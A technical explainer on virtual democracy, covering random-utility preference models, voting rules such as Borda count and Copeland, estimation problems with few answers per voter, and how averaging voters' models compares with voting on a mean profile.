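# Aggregating learned preference models with Borda count and related voting rules

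## Background: from pairwise choices to a vote among models

Virtual democracy is a way to automate a recurring decision. Its designers ask people to choose between pairs of hypothetical options, then fit a statistical model of each person's preferences to those choices. When a real decision arrives, they use the models to predict how each person would rank the options, and they combine the predicted rankings with a voting rule. One such rule is Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. According to *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the method gets its name because the models act as virtual voters in place of the real ones.

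Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, worked out the method for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it hits a wall and its three passengers die, one of them a young girl. If it swerves, the victims are an athlete and his dog, who have stepped into the road against the signal. Ethicists have long argued over such cases without settling on a principle that an engineer could write into software, so Noothigattu and colleagues proposed relying on public opinion. There is no time to hold a vote just before a crash, and people can't vote in advance on every possible crash because some features, such as a passenger's age, vary continuously, which makes the number of possible crashes infinite. But a few dozen questions may be enough to learn roughly how a person weighs age against, say, the number of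 victims, and those weights can be used to predict the person's choice in a crash they never considered.

Predicting votes also helps when there are too many options for people to judge, even if the decision isn't urgent. Kahng and colleagues worked with a charity that distributes donated food. Its decisions can wait a little, but voters would have to compare hundreds of possible recipients for each donation. Online deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh have the same problem, since thousands of participants submit opinions and no participant can read them all. According to *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026), these platforms increasingly fill the gaps with predicted votes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same approach to choose among AI systems' answers. A model fitted to 20 comparisons represents each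 member of a jury, and these models vote on the best answer.

The idea first appeared in two position papers. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked whether the ethical principles of a group of people and machines that decide together could be treated as the preferences of one more "dummy" participant. They expected voting theory to provide some of the answers, but cautioned that elections usually have many voters and few candidates, whereas in automated decisions the candidates can far outnumber the voters and are often combinations of features. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) came closer to the eventual design when they raised the possibility of "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". They argued that individuals'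 idiosyncratic moral mistakes may cancel out in the aggregate. Voting would not remove a prejudice that most voters share, however.

### The four steps

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps.

1. **Data collection.** Each voter compares pairs of options, a few dozen in all. A list of features describes each option; in the car example these include the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species. The answers came from the Moral Machine website, which about 1.3 million people had used.
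2. **Learning.** A model fitted to one voter's comparisons predicts that voter's preferences over all possible options, including options that the voter never saw.
3. **Summarisation.** The designers merge the individual models into a single model, which should approximate the preferences of the whole electorate.
4. **Aggregation.** When a decision comes up, the summary model supplies predicted preferences over the few options actually available, and a voting rule picks the winner.

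In the car example, the fourth step is used only as a last resort, after every technical means of avoiding the accident has failed and the law has not settled what to do. The third step saves time, because a car with failed brakes cannot wait for a million models to be queried, but the models can be merged offline beforehand. Kahng and colleagues had a small electorate and no such time pressure, so they skipped summarisation and predicted every voter's ranking at the time of the decision. The choice of voting rule can matter a great deal when the models are kept separate, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that it hardly matters with the merged model.

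### Random-utility models

People who face the same choice twice do not always answer the same way, so a model of their preferences has to allow for noise. A random-utility model gives each option a utility equal to a fixed part μ plus a noise term with a known distribution. Sorting the options from highest to lowest utility produces a ranking, so the probability of the ranking b, a, c is the probability that b's utility exceeds a's and a's exceeds c's. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) credits the idea to Louis Thurstone (1927) and Daniel McFadden (1974).

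The members of the family differ in the noise. In the **Thurstone–Mosteller (TM) model** the utilities are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Noothigattu and colleagues set the variance to 1/2, which makes the arithmetic simple. The difference between two independent normal utilities is itself normal, its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, here 1. Option a beats option b when this difference is positive, so

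P(a beats b) = Φ(μ_a − μ_b),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With equal μ the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 0.5 gives a about a 69% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 84%, and a gap of 2 gives it 98%.

In the **Plackett–Luce (PL) model** the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose standard form has the distribution function exp(−e^(−g)), and every option has the same scale γ. This choice looks odd until one sees what it buys. Define the strength of option a as s_a = e^(μ_a/γ). The probability that a comes first among any set of options is then its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths in the set, and for two options

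P(a beats b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b),

which is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the reason. If ξ is a standard Gumbel variable, e^(−ξ) follows an exponential distribution, the distribution of the waiting time until a random event. Picking the option with the highest utility therefore amounts to starting one random clock per option, with the strengths as rates, and seeing which clock rings first. A clock with rate 3 in a set whose rates add up to 6 rings first half the time.

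Drawing a ranking from the PL model means picking the first option with probability proportional to its strength, then picking the second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. Suppose a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1. The ranking a, b, c has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The other two rankings that place a above b are a, c, b with probability 1/6 and c, a, b with probability 1/10. The three probabilities add up to 3/5, which matches the pairwise formula for a against b, 3/(3 + 2), where the strength of c doesn't appear.

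That match is an instance of consistency, a property that virtual democracy needs. The textbook models describe rankings over one fixed, finite list, but the options in a future decision may come from an infinite range. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore use a **permutation process**, a rule that assigns a probability distribution over rankings to every finite set of options. The process is consistent if deleting the extra options from every ranking of a larger set leaves the smaller set's distribution. Under mild conditions, every consistent process can be reproduced by assigning random utilities to the options and sorting by utility. TM and PL extend to consistent permutation processes given a formula that computes μ for any option from its features.

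### Profiles and voting rules

In voting theory, a profile records the ballots of an electorate. When it does not matter who cast which ballot, the profile can be reduced to the share of voters who chose each possible ranking. Four options allow 24 rankings, so a profile over four options is a list of 24 shares that add up to 1. A permutation process yields the same kind of list, with probabilities in place of shares, which is why a voting rule can be applied to a statistical model.

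The probability a model assigns to a ranking can mean two things. In a model of a single voter, a probability of 0.3 means 30% confidence that the voter ranks the options this way. In a model of society, it means that 30% of people do. The **mean profile**, which averages all voters' predicted ranking distributions with equal weight for each voter, connects the two. Neither interpretation assumes that one ranking is correct. An older tradition, which *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, assumes that there is a true order of merit and treats ballots as noisy evidence about it. In virtual democracy, models estimate what each particular voter prefers.

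A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, a set of tied winners or a full ranking. Different rules can return different results for the same profile, even an ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
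| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

Under **plurality**, the option with the most first places wins. A has 8, B has 7, C has 6 and D has none, so A wins, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last.

With four options, **Borda count** gives an option 3 points for each voter who ranks it first, 2 for each who ranks it second, 1 for each who ranks it third and 0 for each who ranks it last. Seven voters rank B first, which gives it 21 points. The groups of 3 and 6 rank it second, which adds 18, and the group of 5 ranks it third, which adds 5. B wins with 44 points, followed by C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20.

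**Copeland's rule** gives an option one point for every other option it beats head-to-head, meaning that more than half of the voters prefer it. A tie earns nothing. C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so it wins with the maximum score of 3.

| Option | First places (plurality) | Borda points | Head-to-head wins (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 44 | 2 |
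| C | 6 | 38 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Plurality and Borda count are both **positional scoring rules**, meaning that a ballot gives each option points that depend only on its position. For m options, Borda count gives m−1 points to the top option, m−2 to the second and so on down to 0, while plurality gives 1 to the top option and 0 to the rest. Copeland's rule is not a positional scoring rule. It uses head-to-head contests, from which one can also compute Borda points. B's 44 points are the 13 votes it gets against A, the 10 it gets against C and the 21 it gets against D. Borda count adds up these votes while Copeland's rule counts victories, so B's narrow loss to C has very little effect on its Borda score but makes it lose the election under Copeland's rule.

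The head-to-head form is convenient for learned models because it gives an option's expected Borda score as the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the others, without computing the probability of every complete ranking. In the PL example with strengths 3, 2 and 1, option a scores 3/5 + 3/4 = 1.35, b scores 1.07 and c scores 0.58.

How often the choice of rule changes the outcome depends on how much the voters differ. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* compared plurality, Borda count, Copeland's rule and a form of instant-runoff voting on juries whose members all came from one historical period. All four rules picked the same answer in 7 of 9 cases. This doesn't show how often they would agree if the voters were divided, because there were only nine cases and the juries were homogeneous by design.

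### What one can ask of a rule

Voting theory often uses three basic conditions, or axioms. A rule is anonymous if the outcome depends only on how many voters cast each ballot, not on who they were. It is neutral if it treats the options alike, so that swapping the names of two options on every ballot swaps them in the result. It is monotonic if moving an option up on some ballots never hurts that option. If the option was winning, it still wins, and any option that was losing to it still loses. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule satisfy all three axioms.

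A rule that is both anonymous and neutral must allow ties. Suppose there are two voters and two options, and each voter prefers a different option. Swapping the voters has the same effect on this profile as swapping the options, so a rule that named a single winner would violate one of the two conditions. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore work with rules that return a set of winners, and their results show that an option is among the winners, possibly alongside others.

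Two further properties matter especially for predicted votes. The first is **stability**. A combination of model and voting rule is stable if the winning option still wins when some of the losers drop out, for example when a list of five options shrinks to three. A car or a charity faces a different list of options at every decision, so without stability its choices could look arbitrary from one day to the next.

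**Robustness** concerns errors in the ballots. Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted votes as on the voters' true preferences. High accuracy on individual votes does not guarantee this. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* tested prediction methods on four public consultations with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes, and found that methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of support. Prediction errors do little harm to a total if they cancel out across voters, but they can reverse the outcome if they all lean the same way.

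### Why a vote and not a sum of utilities

Each fitted model gives every option a numerical utility, but these utilities have no common unit across voters. This is a problem for adding them up and choosing the option with the highest total, even though that method seems simpler and would use information about strength of preference that a ranking discards.

Suppose the noise in the TM model has standard deviation σ. A voter then picks a over b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / (σ√2)), which depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. For example, a voter with a utility gap of 1 and noise of variance 1/2 chooses a 84% of the time, and so does a voter with a gap of 10 and ten times the standard deviation. No number of further comparisons will distinguish them. Setting the variance to 1/2 for everybody expresses each voter's utilities in units of that voter's own noise, so the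 two gaps appear equal even though they differ. The PL model has the same feature. In the form used in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), an option's strength is e^(λu), where u is the utility and λ the sharpness of the voter's choices, so only the product λu matters.

A large fitted utility gap may therefore mean that a voter cares strongly, or only that the voter answers consistently. Noothigattu and colleagues raise a related objection to parallel work on kidney exchange, in which researchers estimated weights for types of patient from people's comparisons and then used them as measures of social benefit. They note that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, this does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

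A small example shows that the unit of utility can change the winner. Three voters choose between a and b. The first voter's fitted utilities put b ahead by 3, and those of the other two put a ahead by 1 each. If the utilities are added, b wins by 3 to 2. If the first voter had cared just as much about the outcome but answered twice as noisily, the fitted gap would have been 1.5 and a would have won. A vote avoids this because each voter has one ballot whatever the size of the gap, so a wins by two ballots to one. In the mean profile, where each ballot is a set of probabilities, a also wins, with about 56% of the vote.

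A drawback of voting is that it ignores differences in how much voters care, even if the first voter really did care three times as much as each of the others. Borda count also imposes its own unit, since each step down a ranking lowers the score by one point whether the voter sees a large gap there or a tiny one. But this unit is the same for everyone and does not depend on how erratically a person answers questions.

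The problem returns in the third of the four steps. Noothigattu and colleagues describe voter i by a parameter vector β_i, which holds one weight per feature, and summarise the electorate by the mean of these vectors. The utility of an option under this **averaged model** is the mean of the voters' fitted utilities, each measured in units of that voter's noise. In the three-voter example, the averaged model puts b ahead, so any sensible voting rule applied to it will pick b, although two of the three voters prefer a. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives every vector the same length before combining them, since rescaling a voter's weights leaves the voter's rankings unchanged. This keeps a consistent voter from outweighing an erratic one, but it is also a convention about units that the comparisons cannot confirm.

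## Estimating a preference model for each voter

Noothigattu and colleagues fit a separate TM model to each voter's answers. They represent each option as a vector x of d features and assume that its mean utility is a weighted sum of these features, μ = β·x, so the weight vector β is the whole model of the voter. Under this assumption, a fifth victim counts as much as the first, and a victim's age matters equally whether or not the victim was crossing legally, unless the designers add features for such effects.

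The model assigns probability Φ(β·(X − Z)) to a voter choosing option X over option Z. This probability depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors. A constant added to every utility would cancel out, so the model needs no intercept. A feature with the same value in both options also cancels out, so the voter's choice gives no information about its weight.

Suppose there are two features, the number of people saved and whether they are crossing legally (1 for yes, 0 for no). A voter would rather save three people crossing on red than one person crossing on green, so the difference vector is (3, 0) − (1, 1) = (2, −1). The voter would also rather save one person crossing on green than one crossing on red, which gives (0, 1). The weights β = (0.5, 0.4) give the two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.66, and the product is 0.48. The weights β = (0.2, 0.8) give 0.34 and 0.79,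 and the product is only 0.27, so the first weights fit the answers better.

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the β that makes this product as large as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over the voter's n comparisons:

L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·(X_j − Z_j)).

This function is concave, which means that it curves downwards everywhere. Its terms are concave because the slope of log Φ keeps falling as the utility gap grows. Moving the gap from −2 to −1 raises log Φ by about 1.9, while moving it from 1 to 2 raises it by only 0.15. Each gap is linear in β, a concave function of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of concave functions. A concave function can't have several separate peaks, so a program that always moves uphill can't get stuck on a lower one, which makes it practical to fit more than a million models. But a concave function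 may have no peak, as with log Φ, which rises forever without reaching its upper limit of zero.

### The Moral Machine data

The Moral Machine website showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session, each about a car with failed brakes. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each option by 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal. The other 20 each count one type of character, such as pregnant women, female doctors or dogs. Some dilemmas isolate a single contrast, such as old against young, while others put random characters on both sides.

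The dataset has 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, an average of about 14 each, or barely more than one session. By October 2017, the website had grown to more than 30 million responses from over 3 million people, according to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018).

Noothigattu and colleagues add a 23rd feature, the total number of characters, which is the sum of the 20 character counts. As a result, no amount of data can determine the weights uniquely. Adding 1 to the weight of every character type and subtracting 1 from the weight of the total leaves every option's utility unchanged, so both versions of β fit any set of answers equally well. This doesn't affect the predictions, but the data can determine at most 22 independent quantities per voter.

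Fourteen answers are few for 22 unknowns, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this number may not be enough for truly accurate models. In their simulations with 10 features, even 30 answers per voter led to the wrong winner about one time in six. In the food-donation project, many voters answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly.

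### When no best estimate exists

A more basic problem with so few answers is that the likelihood may have no maximum. Suppose the model has one feature, the number of lives saved, and a voter answers 14 questions in which the two options differ only by one life. If the voter always saves the extra life, the log-likelihood is 14 log Φ(β), which is −2.42 at β = 1, −0.32 at β = 2 and −0.02 at β = 3. It keeps rising as β increases, so no finite β maximizes it. If the voter had chosen the other option once, the estimate would be finite, because the likelihood would be highest where Φ(β) = 13/14, at a β of about 1.47.

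With several features, the same thing can happen to a voter who answers all kinds of questions. Let D_j = X_j − Z_j be the difference vectors of the n comparisons, and suppose they are linearly independent, which is possible only if n is no larger than d. Then the n equations β·D_j = 1 have a solution, and this β favours the chosen option in every comparison. Multiplying it by a number c makes every gap equal to c, so the log-likelihood becomes n log Φ(c), which rises towards zero as c grows but never reaches it.

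The equations have a solution whatever signs appear on their right-hand sides, so the model could still fit perfectly if the voter had given the opposite answer to any of the questions. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the voter is consistent or that the linear model is right. This is likely true of a typical Moral Machine voter, who made 14 comparisons when there are 22 independent quantities to estimate. However, some voters answered more questions, and some dilemmas may have produced linearly dependent differences.

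Even when the differences are dependent, a finite estimate may not exist, as the voter with one feature shows. For the Bradley–Terry model, this method is equivalent to logistic regression, for which *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states the exact condition. A finite estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero weight vector classifies at least one answer correctly and at least one incorrectly. The data are completely separated if some weight vector classifies every answer correctly. In quasi-complete separation, the best vectors classify no answer incorrectly but leave some as ties, and there is still no finite estimate. *On functional logistic regression* (2018) traces these results to papers from 1981 and 1984.

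The problem also affects models based on Φ (probit models) and can occur in very large samples. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a probit regression with about 5.5 million observations and only 37 explanatory variables. The risk depends on the number of features relative to the number of answers and on the size of the utility gaps relative to the noise. A voter with strong preferences seldom gives a contradictory answer, so even a fairly long questionnaire may leave the estimate infinite.

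Software may not report separation. When *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) ran a standard fitting routine on separated data, the weights grew at every iteration while the log-likelihood flattened out. A routine that stops when the improvement becomes small will return large but finite weights, whose size depends on the stopping rule. According to *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation*, solving a linear program before fitting can detect separation.

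The direction of β is uncertain too. In the example with two features, any vector fits both answers if the weight on legality is positive and the weight on each life is more than half the weight on legality. The weights (2, 1) and (0.6, 1) both qualify, but they give opposite results for the choice between saving two people crossing on red and one crossing on green, where the difference vector is (1, −1). The first gives a gap of 1 in favour of the two people and the second a gap of 0.4 in favour of the one, so the voter's answers don't determine which option the voter would prefer.

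Noothigattu and colleagues describe their estimator as maximum likelihood and mention no penalty, prior or stopping rule in the main text or the appendix. Their description therefore does not determine β_i for voters with separated answers. They may have used software that kept the weights finite, but a reader trying to reproduce the 1.3 million models would have to guess how. The guess matters because a voter with a longer β_i has more influence on the averaged model.

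### What a penalty or prior adds

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights and maximise

L(β) − |β|² / (2τ²),

where |β| is the length of the vector and τ is a number that the designers choose. This is the same as assuming, before seeing any answers, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and then taking the most probable β given the answers. The log-likelihood can never exceed zero, while the penalty grows without limit, so weights beyond a certain size always make the total worse. A finite maximum now exists. It is also unique, because the penalty curves in every direction, including the direction that the redundant total of characters left flat.

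For a voter with separated answers, the prior determines the length of β. The table shows the results for the voter who saved the extra life all 14 times.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Estimated β | Predicted probability of saving the extra life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 95% |
| 10 | 3.21 | 99.9% |

All three estimates favour saving the extra life, but the first treats the voter as nearly indifferent and the last as nearly certain. A longer β always fits the answers better, so only the prior limits its length. With several features, as in most cases, the prior also affects the direction of β, because it selects one of the many vectors that fit the answers. For example, if the options in each of a voter's dilemmas had the same number of dogs, the estimated weight on dogs stays at exactly zero. The model then treats the voter as indifferent to dogs, even though no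 dilemma tested this.

The penalty also depends on the units of the features. Measuring age in decades rather than years multiplies its weight by ten and its contribution to the penalty by a hundred, so the designers need to put the features on comparable scales first. They can choose τ by setting some answers aside and checking which value predicts them best. Fourteen answers are too few to choose a separate τ for each voter, but the designers can use this method if all voters share the same τ.

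### Learning from other voters' answers

Hierarchical estimation goes further by learning both the centre and the spread of the prior from the voters. Kim and colleagues assume that each voter's weights come from a normal distribution for the voter's group, such as a country, and estimate the group's distribution and the individual weights together. A voter who answered few questions gets weights close to the group's average, while the weights of a voter who answered many can differ more from it.

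The estimate of a single weight is approximately a weighted average of the value suggested by the voter's own answers and the group mean. Suppose a voter's answers point to a weight of 2 with variance 1, and the group's weights have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. Each source counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, so the voter's answers count for 1/5 and the group for 4/5. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If more answers still pointed to 2 but reduced the first variance to 0.25, the estimate would rise to 1.25.

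The method also estimates correlations between weights. A group that highly values saving infants will probably value saving pregnant women too, so an answer about one shifts the estimate for the other. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of weights by describing the characters with 18 abstract features, such as "old" or "female", so a voter's answer about an old man also informs the estimate for an old woman. They use a logistic curve where Noothigattu and colleagues use Φ, but this makes little difference to the argument.

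Kim and colleagues tested the method on the first 13 answers of 10,000 Moral Machine respondents. Using samples of 4 to 128 people, they fitted the models to eight answers per person and predicted the other five. One comparison model treated each person separately with a fixed normal prior, which makes it the closest of the comparison models to the estimates of Noothigattu and colleagues. Its accuracy did not improve as the sample grew, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate, and with larger samples it did better than the separate models. It also did better than a model that gave everyone the same weights on the abstract features, so modelling individual differences improved predictions even with eight answers per person. Kim and colleagues show these gains only on a graph and give no percentages in the text.

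Noothigattu and colleagues suggest this method to make up for their shortage of answers. It also prevents infinite estimates, because the group's distribution acts as a prior. But the length of a consistent voter's β depends partly on how consistent the other voters are, and a voter with unusual views and few answers gets a model that resembles the majority's. This may improve predictions on average while making the electorate look more united than it is, which is a drawback in a procedure meant to give every person a vote.

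*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) takes a simpler approach to the Moral Machine data and treats each country as a voter. It fits one Bradley–Terry model with 24 weights to all the answers from each country. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model gets less than half of its own training data right, which leaves 137 countries. A thousand answers are far better than 14 for estimating 24 weights, but each "voter" now combines people who may disagree, and a small country has the same vote as a large one.

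### Answers that change from day to day

All these methods assume that a voter has a fixed β and that departures from it are random noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people recruited online which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions on different days over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in varying order.

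The results come from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, people answered the easy recurring questions consistently more than 99% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they deviated from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every recurring question. Haste does not seem to explain the deviations, because the unusual answers to the controversial questions took longer on average than the usual ones.

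This much is compatible with a fixed β. In the TM model, a voter with a utility gap of 1.1 picks the less preferred option about 14% of the time, and answers should vary more often as the gap shrinks. Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. On the controversial questions, people were more consistent when their fitted utilities for the two patients were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). A person who is nearly indifferent can give different answers on different days without changing their mind, and a model that predicts a probability near one half describes that person correctly.

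Boerstler and colleagues then looked for changes in the underlying preferences by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different days agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people.

Part of the disagreement comes from estimation error, because 60 answers don't determine a model exactly. To measure this error, Boerstler and colleagues applied a fixed decision rule to the same questions and fitted models to its answers. These models agreed on 88.6% of pairs, so estimation error alone could account for about 11% disagreement. People's models disagreed on about 20%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But the fixed rule had no randomness, so a person with a constant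 β and noisy answers would also produce models that disagree more than the rule's did.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of change, from a larger study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney decisions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The models fitted to different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Independent noise in each answer would not produce this trend, so it suggests that some preferences really did drift.

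Keswani and colleagues divided the participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. The error rate of individual models was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below the median on both measures than for the 147 above it on both. This gap partly follows from how the groups were defined, since no model can predict erratic answers well. More tellingly, models trained on one session usually made more errors for the unstable group as more questions passed. This increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

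If β drifts, adding more answers does not bring the estimate closer to a single true preference, because the answers describe the voter at different times. Designers then have to decide which period's preferences the model should represent. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. These participants may have grown tired and begun to take shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers deserve more weight, or practice may have clarified what they cared about, in which case the later ones do. Designers cannot tell which explanation is right from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

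Both studies used hypothetical patients and lay participants, and neither covered more than a couple of weeks. Doctors might be more consistent, and answers might change more over longer intervals. The Moral Machine data cannot show whether voters' answers about car crashes change over time, because a typical voter completed only one session.

Unstable answers also make it harder to reduce the number of questions. A designer who can ask for only a few dozen comparisons might use active learning, which chooses each comparison based on the voter's earlier answers. The most informative comparisons are those where the voter is nearly indifferent, because they show where the voter's preference switches from one option to the other. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, people's answers to those comparisons are also the least stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference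 Elicitation* (2024) therefore advises designers to consider how variable they expect people's answers to be, and whether their modelling assumptions hold, before they use active learning.

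## One model per voter or one model for everybody

Designers can turn individual comparisons into a joint decision in three ways. They can keep a separate model for each voter, average the predicted rankings into a mean profile, and apply Borda count to it. They can average the voters' weight vectors into a single model and pick the option with the highest utility. Or they can fit one pooled model to everybody's comparisons.

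The mean profile is the natural benchmark because it gives every voter equal weight and doesn't merge their models beforehand. If the feature vectors of options a and b differ by D = a − b, voter i prefers a to b with probability Φ(β_i·D), and the mean of these probabilities over all voters is a's support against b. Computing Borda scores requires this support for every pair of options. Ten options form 45 pairs, so 1.3 million voters require about 59 million values of Φ.

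Noothigattu and colleagues used the averaged model because they considered the mean profile too slow to compute for a car with failed brakes. Sampling the voters would make speed a weaker reason to merge their models. A random sample of 10,000 voters, drawn in advance, would usually estimate each option's support to within one percentage point and need only 450,000 values of Φ for ten options.

### What averaging the weights preserves

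Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a single model whose rankings come as close as possible to the mean profile, but the TM model has no explicit formula for the probability of a ranking, so they matched utilities instead. Voter i's utility for option x is normal with mean β_i·x and variance 1/2. If the N voters' utilities are independent, their average is normal with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N), where β̄ is the mean of the voters' weight vectors.

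Their Proposition 5.1 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It states that β̄ minimises the divergence between the average utility of x and the utility of x in a single TM model with weights β. For these two normal distributions, the divergence works out as

½ log N + 1/(2N) − ½ + (β·x − β̄·x)².

Only the last term depends on β, and it is zero when β = β̄. This holds for every x, so the designers don't need to know which options will come up.

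However, the proposition is about utilities and gives no guarantee about rankings. With 1.3 million voters, even the minimum divergence is about 6.5, because the average of so many independent utilities has almost no noise while the TM model has noise of variance 1/2. One could instead match the utility of a randomly drawn voter, which follows a mixture of N normal distributions. The answer would again be β̄, since only the mean of the distribution matters when the variance of the model is fixed. But both methods match one option at a time, whereas a ranking depends on how each voter's utilities for different options compare.

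As in the earlier example with three voters, one large gap can then outweigh two small ones.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a minus utility of b | −0.8 | −0.8 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Probability of preferring a | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.999 | 0.474 |

The averaged model picks a because the mean gap is positive, and it predicts 68% support for a, since Φ(0.47) = 0.68. In the mean profile, a has only 47.4% support, so Borda count picks b, as does any other rule that follows the majority when there are two options. An electorate of a million with the same three gaps in equal proportions would give the same two results.

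Voter 3 outweighs the other two in the averaged model once the third gap exceeds 1.6, but can never do so in the mean profile. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the three probabilities add up to at most 1.42, less than the 1.5 needed for a tie. A voter's certainty still affects the mean profile, as a later section explains, but only up to a limit.

The two routes agree more often when the gaps are small. Near zero, Φ is almost a straight line, Φ(g) ≈ 0.5 + 0.4g, so the mean of the probabilities follows the mean of the gaps. At a gap of 0.5 the line gives 0.70 and the true value is 0.69, but at a gap of 3 the line gives 1.70 and the true value is 0.999. Averaging is therefore most likely to go wrong when some voters have much larger fitted gaps than others.

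### How often the two routes agree

Noothigattu and colleagues first compared the averaged model with Borda count on the mean profile in a simulation. They drew each voter's ten weights from normal distributions with variance 1, whose means they had drawn at random between −1 and 1. Each decision had five options. They used the true weight vectors, so there was no estimation error in the weights, and they estimated the mean profile by sampling rankings from the voters' models. As the number of voters grew, the share of decisions on which the two methods picked the same winner rose to 93.9%. It reached 96.2% with three options instead of five, and 94.7% with 20 features instead of ten.

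The Moral Machine comparison used the 1.3 million fitted models and 3,000 test decisions. The two routes agreed on 98.2% of decisions with two options. Agreement fell gradually as the number of options increased, to 95.1% with ten. Ten options leave much more room for disagreement than two, so 95.1% is a good result.

These percentages measure how well one summary of the fitted models reproduces another. If the models predict the voters' preferences incorrectly, both approaches can select the same option even though the voters would have rejected it. Noothigattu and colleagues say they cannot check this with the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

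An overall rate of agreement also depends on how many of the decisions are lopsided. If nearly every voter would rather save five people than one dog, almost any summary will get that decision right. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the disagreements are near-ties, where little is lost by choosing either option, or cases like the one with three voters, where a minority with large fitted gaps overrides a majority.

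### Why the simulation favours averaging

The simulated voters came from a distribution for which averaging works unusually well. Let m be the mean of the distribution of weight vectors. For a given pair of options, the voters' utility gaps β_i·D follow a normal distribution with mean m·D and variance |D|², where |D| is the length of D. A voter prefers a when this gap plus a standard normal noise term is positive. For a voter drawn at random, the sum of the gap and the noise is normal with mean m·D and variance 1 + |D|². In a large population, a's support against b is therefore

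Φ(m·D / √(1 + |D|²)).

This is more than one half exactly when m·D is positive. As the number of voters grows, the averaged model's vector β̄ approaches m, so the model ranks a above b in exactly the same cases. It therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, and its top-ranked option beats every other option head-to-head.

It is enough that the weight vectors are spread symmetrically around their mean, so that every voter who deviates in one direction has a counterpart who deviates equally far in the other. The distribution doesn't have to be normal or have a particular variance. The electorate of three isn't symmetric, because it has one large gap on one side and two small ones on the other. A simulation with symmetric voters can't show how much damage such an electorate would do. The Moral Machine test is more informative than the simulation because the researchers didn't choose the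 distribution its voters came from.

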